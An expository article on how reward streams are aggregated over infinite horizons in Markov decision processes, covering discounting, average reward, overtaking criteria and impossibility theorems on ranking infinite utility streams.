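# Aggregating rewards over infinite horizons: sums, discounting, averages and their alternatives

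## Reward streams, policies and the problem of comparing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do by acting and receiving rewards, numbers that measure how well each step went. Operations research uses the same model for inventories, queues and machine replacement. Often the task has no natural end, as with a controller in a chemical plant, and the modeller treats it as running forever. The rewards then form an infinite sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, called a reward stream. Judging which behaviour is better requires an aggregation rule, or optimality criterion, which assigns each stream a value or at least ranks the streams. Two common rules are a sum that gives later rewards less weight and the long-run average reward per step. These can disagree about which behaviour is best, and there are many alternatives.

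The model dates from the 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, report that many experts count Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games as its first study, because a single-player stochastic game is exactly this model. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, examined the long-run behaviour of a recurrence from a problem about replacing industrial equipment. Ronald Howard's 1960 book began the systematic study of the model.

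### Agent, environment and policy

At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives the reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. Both the reward and the new state may be random. If their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The chapter also places the reward outside the agent, even when the agent's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

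One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. A search that starts with a high battery may leave it high or low. A search that starts with a low battery may drain it completely, in which case the robot has to be rescued and the reward is −3. Suppose that a search yields 2 cans, waiting yields 1 and recharging yields 0, and that a search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 3/4.

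A policy determines how the agent chooses actions. The simplest policies, called stationary and deterministic, always assign the same action to a given state. Under other policies, the choice can depend on the full history or be made at random with set probabilities. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, define an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy, including history-dependent and randomized ones. They add that under several common criteria some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, so it is enough to search among those.

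Suppose the robot starts with a high battery, searches whenever the battery is high and recharges whenever it is low. Its first reward is 2. The next two rewards are 2, 2 with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, 2, 0 with probability 0.1875, and 0, 2 with probability 0.25. The probability of any longer beginning is the product of the probabilities of each action under the policy and of each transition. Feinberg and Shwartz cite a theorem of Ionescu Tulcea by which a starting state and a policy together fix one probability distribution over complete infinite trajectories, and so over reward streams. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery over reward streams. If the robot always waits, for example, it receives 1, 1, 1, … with certainty.

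The standard way to value a lottery is its expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. For instance, the robot's expected reward at its second step is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. Using expected value implies a particular attitude to risk. Puterman and Chan compare a sure 100 dollars with an even chance of 200 dollars or nothing. An agent that maximizes expected value is risk neutral, meaning it is indifferent between the two. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of the money takes the sure sum, and one that maximizes the expected square takes the gamble. Most of the MDP literature assumes risk neutrality.

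### An endless stream has no obvious total

Ranking policies requires ranking the reward streams they produce, and an endless stream has no obvious total. If a game ends after a fixed number of steps, its rewards add up to a finite number. But an agent that receives 1 at every step for ever has an infinite sum, and so does an agent that receives 2 at every step, though hardly anyone would call the two equally well off. Pole-balancing, another example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has the same problem. A cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, and someone resets the pole after each fall. If every step without a fall earns 1 and the run never ends, a controller that never drops the pole and one that drops it at every hundredth step both collect an infinite sum.

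An MDP specifies states, actions, probabilities and rewards, but not how to compare reward streams. Puterman and Chan call this a Markov decision *process*, and call it a Markov decision *problem* only once someone adds a criterion for comparing the streams.

Where each policy leads to one stream for certain, a bare ranking of streams is enough. Where chance enters, it usually is not. To weigh a 60% chance of one stream against a 40% chance of another, the agent needs to know by how much one is better, so the expected-value approach asks for a number for every stream. Tasks that do end need no separate treatment. The modeller adds a final state that leads only to itself and pays nothing, and a three-step game with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes the endless stream 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …

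Three rules recur throughout the literature:

- The **total** is the limit of the running sum, $\lim_{T\to\infty}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$.
- The **discounted sum** is $\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to just below 1, multiplies a reward's weight for every step of delay.
- The **average**, or gain, is the limit of the running sum per step, $\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$.

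When a policy's rewards depend on chance, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, take the expected value of the sum of the first $T$ rewards before letting $T$ grow. They present the average and the discounted sum as two historical responses to the same problem, that the total reward may be infinite. Howard examined the average in 1960, and in 1962 David Blackwell turned to the discounted sum, which Bellman had already studied. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still presents both, as two settings for the same kind of agent.

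### Value now from value later

Even with a rule for comparing reward streams, an agent cannot compare every possible future one by one, because the number of futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. Bellman's idea was to split the future after its first step, so that the value of a situation is the immediate reward combined with the value of what follows.

Take an agent with two decisions to make, whose rewards simply add. At the start it can go left, which pays 4 and leads to state $x$, or right, which pays 1 and leads to state $y$ or state $z$ with equal probability. The second decision ends the task. At $x$ the agent can collect 1 or 0, at $y$ it can collect 8 or 3, and at $z$ it can collect 2 or 0. Work from the end. A sensible agent collects 1 at $x$, 8 at $y$ and 2 at $z$, so these are the values of the three states. Now the first decision needs only those three numbers:

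- left: 4 + 1 = 5
- right: 1 + (½ × 8 + ½ × 2) = 6

Right is better, although it pays less at once. The agent never had to compare complete plans (there are six of them, two that begin on the left and four that begin on the right). It solved one small choice at each state and carried the result back. In symbols, with $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$:

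$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

This is a Bellman equation. If an agent follows a fixed policy, the policy's own action, or its mixture of actions, replaces the maximum.

An endless task has no last step, so its values cannot be computed backward from the end. The unknown $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, and whether the equation has a solution depends on how the present reward is combined with the value of the future. For example, a single state might lead back to itself and give a reward of 1 each time. With plain addition, the equation is $V = 1 + V$, which has no finite solution. If the future counts for half, the equation is $V = 1 + \tfrac12 V$, and the solution is 2.

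The discounted version of the equation multiplies the value of the next state by $\gamma$. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a small grid world. An agent wanders at random over 25 cells with $\gamma = 0.9$ and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One special cell gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to the bottom row, where bumps are likely and the value is −1.3. The special cell's value is therefore only 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8. A second special cell gives a reward of 5 and sends the agent to a cell with a small positive value, which raises the second special cell's value to 5.3.

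One number per state is not always enough. For the average reward, Feinberg and Shwartz give a pair of equations with two unknowns for each state, and one of those unknowns is the average.

### Where the agent ends up

Over an infinite run, much depends on which states the agent keeps returning to. Under a stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Dewanto and Gallagher set out the usual classification. A state is recurrent if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and hence returns infinitely often. It is transient if the expected number of visits is finite, so the agent eventually stops visiting it. Recurrent states form classes. Within a class, every state can reach every other, and no path leads out. A chain with a single recurrent class is unichain, even if it also has transient states. A chain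 with two or more is multichain, and the starting state or chance along the way determines which class the agent ends up in.

A state can be recurrent under one policy and transient under another, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) points out. But all policies that give every available action positive probability have the same recurrent and transient states.

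Being communicating, by contrast, is a property of the environment. An MDP is communicating if, for each pair of states, some stationary policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. The can-collecting robot's MDP is communicating because searching can take the battery from high to low, and recharging takes it back. But under the policy of always waiting, the robot stays in whichever state it started in, so the chain has two recurrent classes.

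Much of the theory assumes a slightly looser condition, that the MDP is weakly communicating. This means it consists of a set of states that can all reach one another, plus possibly some states that are transient under every policy. In such an MDP the best achievable average is the same from every starting state. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this fact. The agent may lose some reward through a bad first move, but it can still get back to the best long-run rate. Without the condition, one early action can permanently prevent the agent from achieving that rate.

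### Four streams from one starting state

Suppose that an agent stands at a starting state with four actions, and that chance plays no part. Each action leads to one stream:

| Choice | $r_0$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 for ever |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 for ever |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 for ever |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 for ever |

Five states are enough for this MDP: the starting state, one intermediate state each for C and D, and two states that lead only back to themselves, one giving a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 2. The first three are transient under every policy. No action leads from the state with reward 1 to the state with reward 2, so the MDP is not even weakly communicating, and an agent that picks A can never reverse that choice.

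A starts far ahead because of one large reward, but it earns 1 less than the others at every step from $r_2$ on. B, C and D are identical from $r_2$ on, so any preference among them has to come from the first two rewards, which add up to 2 in B and to 3 in both C and D. C and D differ only in how they divide that 3 between the two steps. An agent that wants its rewards early has a reason to prefer C, an agent that dislikes going a step without a reward has a reason to prefer D, and an agent that only adds up the rewards has no reason to prefer either.

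In each of the six possible pairs of streams, each stream is ahead at some step and behind at another. Because no stream is at least as good as another at every step, we need a theory to say which is best.

So the answer depends on the rule. An agent that considers only the first reward takes A, while one that ignores all rewards before $r_2$ rejects A and cannot choose among the other three. The two common rules also differ in how they treat early rewards. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) observes that the infinitely long tail of a stream determines its average, while the discounted sum also depends on the early rewards.

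## Adding up rewards without discounting

The simplest rule is to add up the rewards, giving late ones the same weight as early ones. The total exists if the running total converges to a finite number. Rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, … total 3, and rewards of 1, ½, ¼, … total 2 even though they never stop.

### When the total exists

The expected total can be finite even when nobody knows when the task will end. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it finds the door, and has a 1 in 4 chance of finding it at each step. It needs 4 steps on average, so its expected total is −4. A policy that never finds the door has a total of −∞ and rightly ranks last. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes maximizing the plain expected total as legitimate in problems like this, where the agent can reach a goal with certainty. It adds that in many realistic domains there is little reason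 to count future rewards for less than present ones.

In a finite MDP, a stationary policy that is certain to reach an end state does so in a finite number of steps on average, so its expected total reward is finite. In other settings, the expected total can be infinite even when the rewards are certain to stop. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, considers a future with a fixed but unknown chance $h$ of ending at each step, where every value of $h$ from 0 up to some ceiling is equally likely. For a given $h$, the future lasts $1/h$ steps on average. The average of $1/h$ over the whole range is infinite because of the values close to 0, so a reward of 1 per step has an infinite expected total.

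### Totals that diverge, oscillate or depend on the order

The streams A, B, C and D all have an infinite total, so the plain sum cannot rank them. For the same reason, it cannot rank 2 for ever above 1 for ever. It also cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of 2, 2, 2, …, with nothing otherwise, from getting 2, 2, 2, … for certain, because both have an infinite expected total. If a coin toss decides between 1 for ever and −1 for ever, the expected total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Dewanto and Gallagher treat an infinite limit as no limit, and do not allow even a comparison between an infinite total and a finite one.

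Other running totals oscillate without approaching a finite limit, ∞ or −∞. The rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … give running totals that alternate between 1 and 0. In Ord's example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, … swing more and more widely.

Even a finite total can depend on the order of the rewards. The rewards 1, −½, ⅓, −¼, … add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. If the same rewards arrive with two negative ones after each positive one, in the order 1, −½, −¼, ⅓, −⅙, −⅛, …, the total is half as much, about 0.347. The positive rewards alone add up to +∞ and the negative ones to −∞, so the total depends on how quickly the sequence goes through each kind. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that such a series, called conditionally convergent, can be reordered to produce any total. An agent whose rewards arrive in a fixed order can still compute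 the total, but it cannot treat their timing as irrelevant.

This last problem does not arise for stationary policies in finite MDPs. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, notes that the expected rewards under such a policy are a repeating pattern plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially. If the total converges, the repeating pattern must be zero, which leaves only the remainder, and this has the same total in any order because it shrinks so fast.

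### Overtaking

Economists encountered divergent totals in the theory of saving. In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its output a nation should save for later generations, and he called it "ethically indefensible" to discount their well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that he avoided the infinite sum by assuming that well-being has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and adding up the shortfalls from it.

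A similar subtraction works on the four streams. Take 2, the level at which B, C and D settle, away from every reward:

- A becomes 8, −1, −1, −1, … and its total is −∞.
- B becomes −2, 0, 0, 0, … and its total is −2.
- C becomes 1, −2, 0, 0, … and its total is −1.
- D becomes 0, −1, 0, 0, … and its total is −1.

Subtracting a reference level from each reward before summing can rank infinite reward streams, but this requires a suitable level to subtract. Sukhamoy Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that the adjusted sums may diverge too.

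Three years later von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, and Atsumi, in a paper on capital accumulation, took a more general approach. They compared running totals directly, without asking whether those totals converge. One stream overtakes another if its running total is higher from some step on:

$$x \succ y \quad\text{if there is a } T \text{ such that}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}x_t>\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}y_t \quad\text{for all } n\ge T$$

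The running totals of the four streams are:

| Rewards received | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| 11 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| 12 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| $n \ge 2$ | $n+9$ | $2n-2$ | $2n-1$ | $2n-1$ |

C's running total equals A's at the tenth reward and exceeds it from the eleventh. B's total exceeds A's from the twelfth. From the second reward on, C and D have equal totals, which are always 1 higher than B's. So C and D tie for first place, B comes next and A is last. A larger first reward would not change A's rank. If it were a million, C would pass A at reward 1,000,001, and the overtaking criterion would still rank C higher.

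C and D tie because overtaking ranks two reward streams equally whenever one can be turned into the other by swapping the dates of two rewards. The running totals are the same once both dates have passed. Overtaking is still sensitive to every reward, because an improvement at one step raises the running total from then on.

A rule can be indifferent to swapping rewards without being indifferent to delaying them. If 1, 1, 1, … starts one step late, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, … and its running total stays 1 behind forever. Delaying 1, 2, 3, … by a step loses more, because the running total falls another 1 behind at every step. Ord argues that no reasonable rule can ignore this. The delayed stream, 0, 1, 2, 3, …, is also what results from subtracting 1 from every reward in the original, which clearly makes it worse.

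To apply overtaking to an MDP, Jonsson first replaces the random reward at each step with its expected value. The can-collecting robot's expected running totals are 2, 3.5, 5.125, … if it searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, and 1, 2, 3, … if it always waits, so waiting never catches up. Taking expected values handles the randomness within a policy, but this method doesn't measure how much a stream of rewards is worth. Ord recommends overtaking to anyone who wants only a ranking, and hyperreals, which include infinite numbers, to anyone who also wants differences and ratios.

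Overtaking can also distinguish between policies whose totals are finite and equal. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019) describes an agent whose only goal is to reach a target state. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise, its expected running total is the probability that it has already arrived. Suppose action $a$ leads to a 0.3 chance of arriving at each step, while action $b$ leads to a chance of 0.5 at the first step and 0.25 at each later one. Both are certain to succeed eventually, so both have an expected total of 1. The probability of not having arrived after $n$ steps is $0.7^n$ under $a$ and $0.5\times0.75^{\,n-1}$ under $b$. The agent is more likely to have arrived under $b$ through the fifth step and under $a$ from the sixth step on, so $a$ overtakes $b$. Yet $b$ arrives sooner on average,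 after 3 steps rather than 3⅓, and has the higher discounted sum at every discount factor. The paper concludes that solving a related discounted problem does not reliably find the overtaking-optimal policy.

Whether $a$ deserves to win is debatable, because its lead over $b$ shrinks towards zero. Jonsson's version of the criterion calls it a tie. His version counts $x$ as at least as good as $y$ if

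$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(x_t-y_t)\ \ge 0$$

The limit inferior (liminf) is the lowest level that the difference keeps returning to or approaching, so $x$'s running total may stay behind forever as long as the gap shrinks to zero. This version agrees with the plain total whenever both totals are finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same claim for its own version, which requires a running total at least as high from some step on. That is not quite right, because its version still ranks $a$ above $b$.

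### Streams that overtaking cannot rank

Consider two streams:

- $x$ = 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … with running totals 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, …
- $y$ = 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … with running totals 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …

The difference between the running totals alternates between +1 and −1 forever. Its liminf is −1 whichever total is subtracted from the other, so neither stream is at least as good as the other by the overtaking criterion. They are therefore incomparable rather than tied. If they were tied, a small bonus would make $x$ better, but adding 0.5 to its first reward changes the differences to 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, …, and the criterion still ranks neither stream above the other.

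An MDP with only three states can produce this pair. Jonsson adapts an example by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller in which two states lead to each other, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 2. From a third state, where the agent starts, it can either collect 1 and move to the state with reward 0, or collect 0 and move to the state with reward 2. If an optimal policy must be at least as good as every other policy, this MDP has none. Jonsson notes that the same can happen in ergodic MDPs, where the influence of the starting state fades with time.

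One solution is to use a weaker definition of optimality. Economists who study growth often call a plan optimal if no other plan overtakes it. Both $x$ and $y$ are then optimal, but both are still optimal when the bonus is added to $x$, so the definition doesn't help an agent choose between them.

A second weakening, due to Arthur Veinott, averages the differences. For $x$ and $y$, the averages of the first one, two, three and more differences are 1, 0, ⅓, 0, ⅕, 0, … These approach 0, so the two streams tie, and now a bonus of any size decides the matter. Jonsson calls the rule average overtaking:

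$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{n=1}^{T}\ \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(x_t-y_t)\ \ge 0$$

Under this rule every finite MDP has an optimal policy, and a stationary one at that.

The tie between $x$ and $y$ can also be supported without averaging, which may look like an arbitrary way to settle an oscillation. Suppose that a ranking is indifferent to swapping two rewards, and that its ordering of two streams stays the same when we add the same stream to both or put the same reward in front of both. Subtracting 0, 1, 1, 1, … from $x$ and $y$ leaves 1, −1, 1, −1, … and 0, 1, −1, 1, …, and the second of these is the first delayed by one step. A delay of two steps would give 0, 0, 1, −1, …, which differs from the undelayed stream only in its first two rewards. Those add up to 0 in both cases, so the two-step delay makes no difference. But if a one-step delay made the stream worse, a second step would make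 it worse still, and if one step improved it, so would the second. The ranking must therefore call $x$ and $y$ equal or leave them unranked.

Jonsson proves a broader result for rankings that meet two further requirements. A gain at any single step must improve a stream's rank, and the ranking must be consistent with how two streams compare when both are cut off at later and later dates. If a policy is optimal among stationary policies under such a ranking, it is also average-overtaking optimal among them.

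Averaging loses some information. Suppose one stream's running total is 1 ahead of another's after 1, 4, 9, 16, … rewards and level with it at all other times. The first stream is never behind and is ahead infinitely often, so the liminf version ranks it higher. But the leads become so rare that the average lead tends to 0, so average overtaking ranks the streams equally.

### The delay problem

A rule can assign every policy a finite total, and rank every pair of policies, without any policy being best. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that can either wait or switch. It receives nothing until it first switches, and if it does so at step $k$ (counting from 1), it receives a single reward of $(k-1)/k$. Switching earns ½ at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Without discounting, waiting one more step before switching always raises the total, but never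 switching earns 0, so no policy is best.

Solving the problem for a finite lifetime and then letting the lifetime grow does not help. An agent that lives for $m$ steps does best to switch at step $m$. As $m$ grows, the switch comes later and later, and the limit of these optimal policies is never to switch. Hutter summarizes this as "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that looks only two steps ahead also never switches. At each step it plans to wait once and then switch, because the reward will be larger, and at the next step it makes the same plan again.

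Weaker versions of overtaking do not help either. Switching at any date is overtaken by switching at the next, so no policy qualifies even under the lenient definition, which requires only that no other policy overtake the chosen one. This does not contradict the existence result for finite MDPs, because the reward here depends on how long the agent has waited, so the state must include a count that grows without limit.

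Discounting produces an answer. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of switching at step $k$ is $0.9^{k-1}(k-1)/k$:

| Switch at step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Discounted value | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.525 |

The best choice is $k=4$. In general, waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as $k<1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, so an agent with $\gamma=0.999$ waits until step 32. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best waiting time again grows without limit, and the limit policy earns nothing. Hutter concludes that one would have to fix $\gamma$ below 1 in advance, and asks how to choose it.

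Waiting can be a problem even when the reward does not keep growing by ever smaller amounts. Suppose the agent can switch at any step to collect a reward of 1, but only once. A best policy now exists, since switching at any step earns the full 1. But waiting one more step is always just as good as switching now, so an agent that breaks every tie in favour of waiting never collects the reward. The Bellman equation does not rule this out. Since waiting gives a reward of 0, the equation is $V=\max(1,\,V)$, and every number from 1 upwards is a solution.

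A more common reply is to accept a policy that is nearly optimal. No policy in Hutter's problem earns 1, but if a shortfall of 0.01 is acceptable, the agent can switch at step 100. However, at step 100 it could reason that waiting until step 200 is also within tolerance, and at step 200 it could reason the same way about step 400. Each postponement is acceptable, but an agent that keeps postponing forever earns 0. It therefore needs either a fixed date or a stopping rule, such as switching as soon as further waiting could add no more than 0.01. The choice of 0.01 is arbitrary, much like the choice of a discount factor, but it limits the loss directly, whereas the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ gives up a quarter of the available reward.

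A plan can also be near-optimal only if the total has a finite upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem, attributed to David Gale, in which infinitely many generations share a cake that never spoils. Each extra bite adds less well-being than the one before, so evening out an unequal division always improves it. But an equal division among all the generations gives each of them nothing, which is the worst outcome. Suppose that a generation's well-being is the square root of its share of the cake. Splitting the cake equally among the first 100 generations yields a total of 10, and splitting it among the first 10,000 yields 100. The total has no upper limit, so no plan comes within 0.01, or any other finite distance, of the best.

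Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems*, report that in a growth model they had studied earlier, a fairly general condition makes the limit of the finite plans optimal by the overtaking criterion. In the cake and switching problems, the limit plan does badly because it forever postpones the payoff that comes at the end of every finite plan.

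## What no rule for endless streams can have at once

Under overtaking, raising any reward makes a stream better and reordering finitely many rewards makes no difference, but some pairs of streams remain unranked. There are rankings that have both properties and cover every pair, but nobody can write one down, and no assignment of real numbers to streams can represent one.

### Rearranging the dates

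Pareto sensitivity requires that a stream ranks higher if it is at least as good at every step and better at some step. Full anonymity requires that no rearrangement of the dates, however extensive, changes a stream's rank. These two requirements contradict each other. Consider:

- $x$ = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- $y$ = 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Since $y$ is better at the second step and equal at every other step, Pareto sensitivity ranks $y$ above $x$. But we can turn $x$ into $y$ by leaving the first 1 in place and moving the next 1 one step earlier, every later 1 two steps earlier and every 0 two steps later. Full anonymity therefore ranks them equally.

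Most of the literature uses a weaker condition, finite anonymity, which requires indifference only when finitely many rewards change places. This cannot conflict with Pareto sensitivity, because rearranging finitely many rewards leaves their sum unchanged, so the reward at one time cannot rise unless the reward at another time falls.

Some infinite rearrangements are harmless too. Suppose we swap steps 0 and 1, steps 2 and 3, and so on. The result can be at least as good at every step only if the two rewards in each pair are equal, in which case nothing has improved. The same reasoning covers any rearrangement that, when repeated, returns each reward to its original step after finitely many rounds. The rearrangement that turned $x$ into $y$ is different, because repeating it moves a reward from step 6 to steps 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, 7 and onwards, never back to step 6. *Intergenerational equity and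 stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010) shows that Pareto-sensitive rankings can satisfy many extensions of finite anonymity.

However, no ranking can adopt all the harmless rearrangements at once. Swapping steps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on is also harmless alone, but doing both sets of swaps in succession moves rewards along an endless chain of steps. Lauwers (2009) finds in *Ordering infinite utility streams* that the largest consistent choices of rearrangements involve free ultrafilters, which nobody can specify explicitly.

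There is another reason to stop at finite anonymity. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $a$ = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and $b$ = 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and that putting the same reward in front of two streams never changes how they compare. Putting 0 in front of $a$ gives $b$, and putting 0 in front of $b$ gives $c$ = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, … So $b$ ties with $c$, and therefore $a$ does too, even though $a$ is better than $c$ at the first step and equal to it afterwards.

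### Continuity

A ranking is continuous if small changes to a stream cannot make its rank jump. More exactly, if a sequence of streams gets arbitrarily close to $z$, and every stream in the sequence ties with $w$, then $z$ must also tie with $w$. The strength of this condition depends on how "close" is defined, and *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) uses two definitions.

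Under the first, a sequence of streams approaches a limit if the rewards at each date do. The streams 1, 0, 0, 0, …, then 0, 1, 0, 0, …, then 0, 0, 1, 0, … approach 0, 0, 0, …, because the reward at each date eventually becomes 0 and stays there. Finite anonymity ranks all these streams as equally good. Continuity then makes 0, 0, 0, … equally good too, which contradicts Pareto sensitivity.

Under the second, stricter meaning, the distance between two streams is their largest difference at any single date, so the streams above are always at distance 1 from 0, 0, 0, … and do not approach it. Even so, no complete ranking can be continuous in this sense and also satisfy finite anonymity and Pareto sensitivity. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, credits this theorem to Diamond.

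A short proof uses a stream $w$ that starts with 0 and continues in ever longer blocks:

0 | 1 | ½, 1 | ⅓, ⅔, 1 | ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | …

Let $z$ be $w$ with its first reward changed from 0 to 1. One block of $w$ contains the hundred rewards 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. We can move its final 1 to the start of the stream, shift the other 99 rewards one place later, and put the initial 0 in the gap. This moves only finitely many rewards, so the new stream ties with $w$. It differs from $z$ only within that block, where each of its rewards is 0.01 lower. Doing the same with the block of a million rewards reduces the difference to 0.000001. Streams that tie with $w$ therefore come arbitrarily close to $z$, so continuity requires $z$ to tie with $w$, but Pareto sensitivity ranks $z$ above $w$.

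This proof also suggests why an agent might reject continuity. A hundred losses of 0.01 add up to 1, which cancels the gain at the first step, but the largest difference at a single date is only 0.01. An agent that cares about totals has no reason to call such a change small. The discounted sum and the average are continuous in this sense. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the average changes by at most $\varepsilon$ and the discounted sum by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

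### A complete ranking exists

Without continuity, the other requirements are compatible. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that a complete ranking can treat infinitely many generations equally. Zame sketches the two-step argument.

The first step ranks one stream above another exactly when, after some finite rearrangement, the first stream is at least as good at every date and better at some date. Among the four streams from the starting state, this ranks C above B, because swapping C's first two rewards gives 0, 3, 2, 2, …, while B is 0, 2, 2, 2, … It ranks D above B for a similar reason. It leaves C and D unranked, because D has no reward as high as C's 3, and C has a 0 while D never falls below 1. It also leaves A unranked against all the others.

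The second step ranks the pairs of streams that the first left unranked. A lemma that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that every partial ranking of this kind extends to a complete one that keeps all the existing preferences. The result satisfies both finite anonymity and Pareto sensitivity. But the partial ranking has many complete extensions, some of which put A above C, D and B, while others put it below all three. The two principles and completeness therefore do not determine what an agent at the starting state should do.

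### No real-valued function represents it

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function from streams to real numbers can satisfy both finite anonymity and Pareto sensitivity, whether or not it is continuous. This holds even if every reward is 0 or 1.

To see why, suppose such a function $f$ exists. List all the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as $q_0, q_1, q_2, \dots$. For each real number $r$ between 0 and 1, let $x^r$ be the stream whose reward at step $t$ is 1 if $q_t<r$ and 0 otherwise. Let $y^r$ be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. By Pareto sensitivity, $f(y^r)>f(x^r)$, so there is an interval between the two values.

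Now take a larger real number $s$. The stream $x^s$ has a 1 wherever $x^r$ does, and also at infinitely many other steps, because there are infinitely many rationals between $r$ and $s$. One of these additional 1s matches the extra 1 in $y^r$, after swapping the rewards at two steps if necessary, and $x^s still has others. So $f(x^s)>f(y^r)$, and the interval for $s$ lies above the interval for $r$. The intervals for different real numbers between 0 and 1 therefore never overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so there must be at least as many rationals as reals. But the rationals can be listed and the reals cannot, so $f$ cannot exist.

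An agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of a real number needs such a function, so it must violate one of the two principles in some cases.

### Nobody can describe it

Svensson's proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. The proof shows that a ranking exists but gives no method for comparing two particular streams. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no such ranking can be described explicitly. Zame confirmed this with an argument from probability.

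Suppose that fair coins determine every reward in two streams $u$ and $v$, each reward being 0 or 1. If the ranking were well behaved, there would be a definite probability that $u$ ranks above $v$. Finite rearrangements cannot affect the comparison, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law this probability is 0 or 1. Since $v$ is just as likely to rank above $u$, and both cannot be certain, both probabilities must be 0. Almost all pairs must therefore tie, so some stream $u^*$ ties with almost every $v$. Reversing the first coin of $v$ gives an equally random stream, which almost certainly ties with $u^*$ too. But then $v$ ties with a stream that differs from it only at the first step, which violates Pareto sensitivity.

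The ranking must therefore be nonmeasurable, meaning that these probabilities do not exist. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that the usual axioms of set theory, with only a weaker form of choice, are consistent with every set of real numbers being measurable. Zame notes that this weaker form is enough for nearly all of formal economics and classical analysis. Those fields' ordinary assumptions therefore cannot be used to prove that a ranking like Svensson's exists. Zame also shows that, even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove from the axioms that a ranking defined by a formula has both properties.

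Zame's paper also makes the stronger claim that every such ranking treats almost all pairs of streams as ties. Greinecker and Nielsen show that this is false in a correction with the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* They modify Svensson's construction so that two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, which almost never happens with random streams. Zame's proof added two quantities in a way that is valid only for measurable sets. The paper's other theorems still hold because their proofs assume measurability and derive a contradiction.

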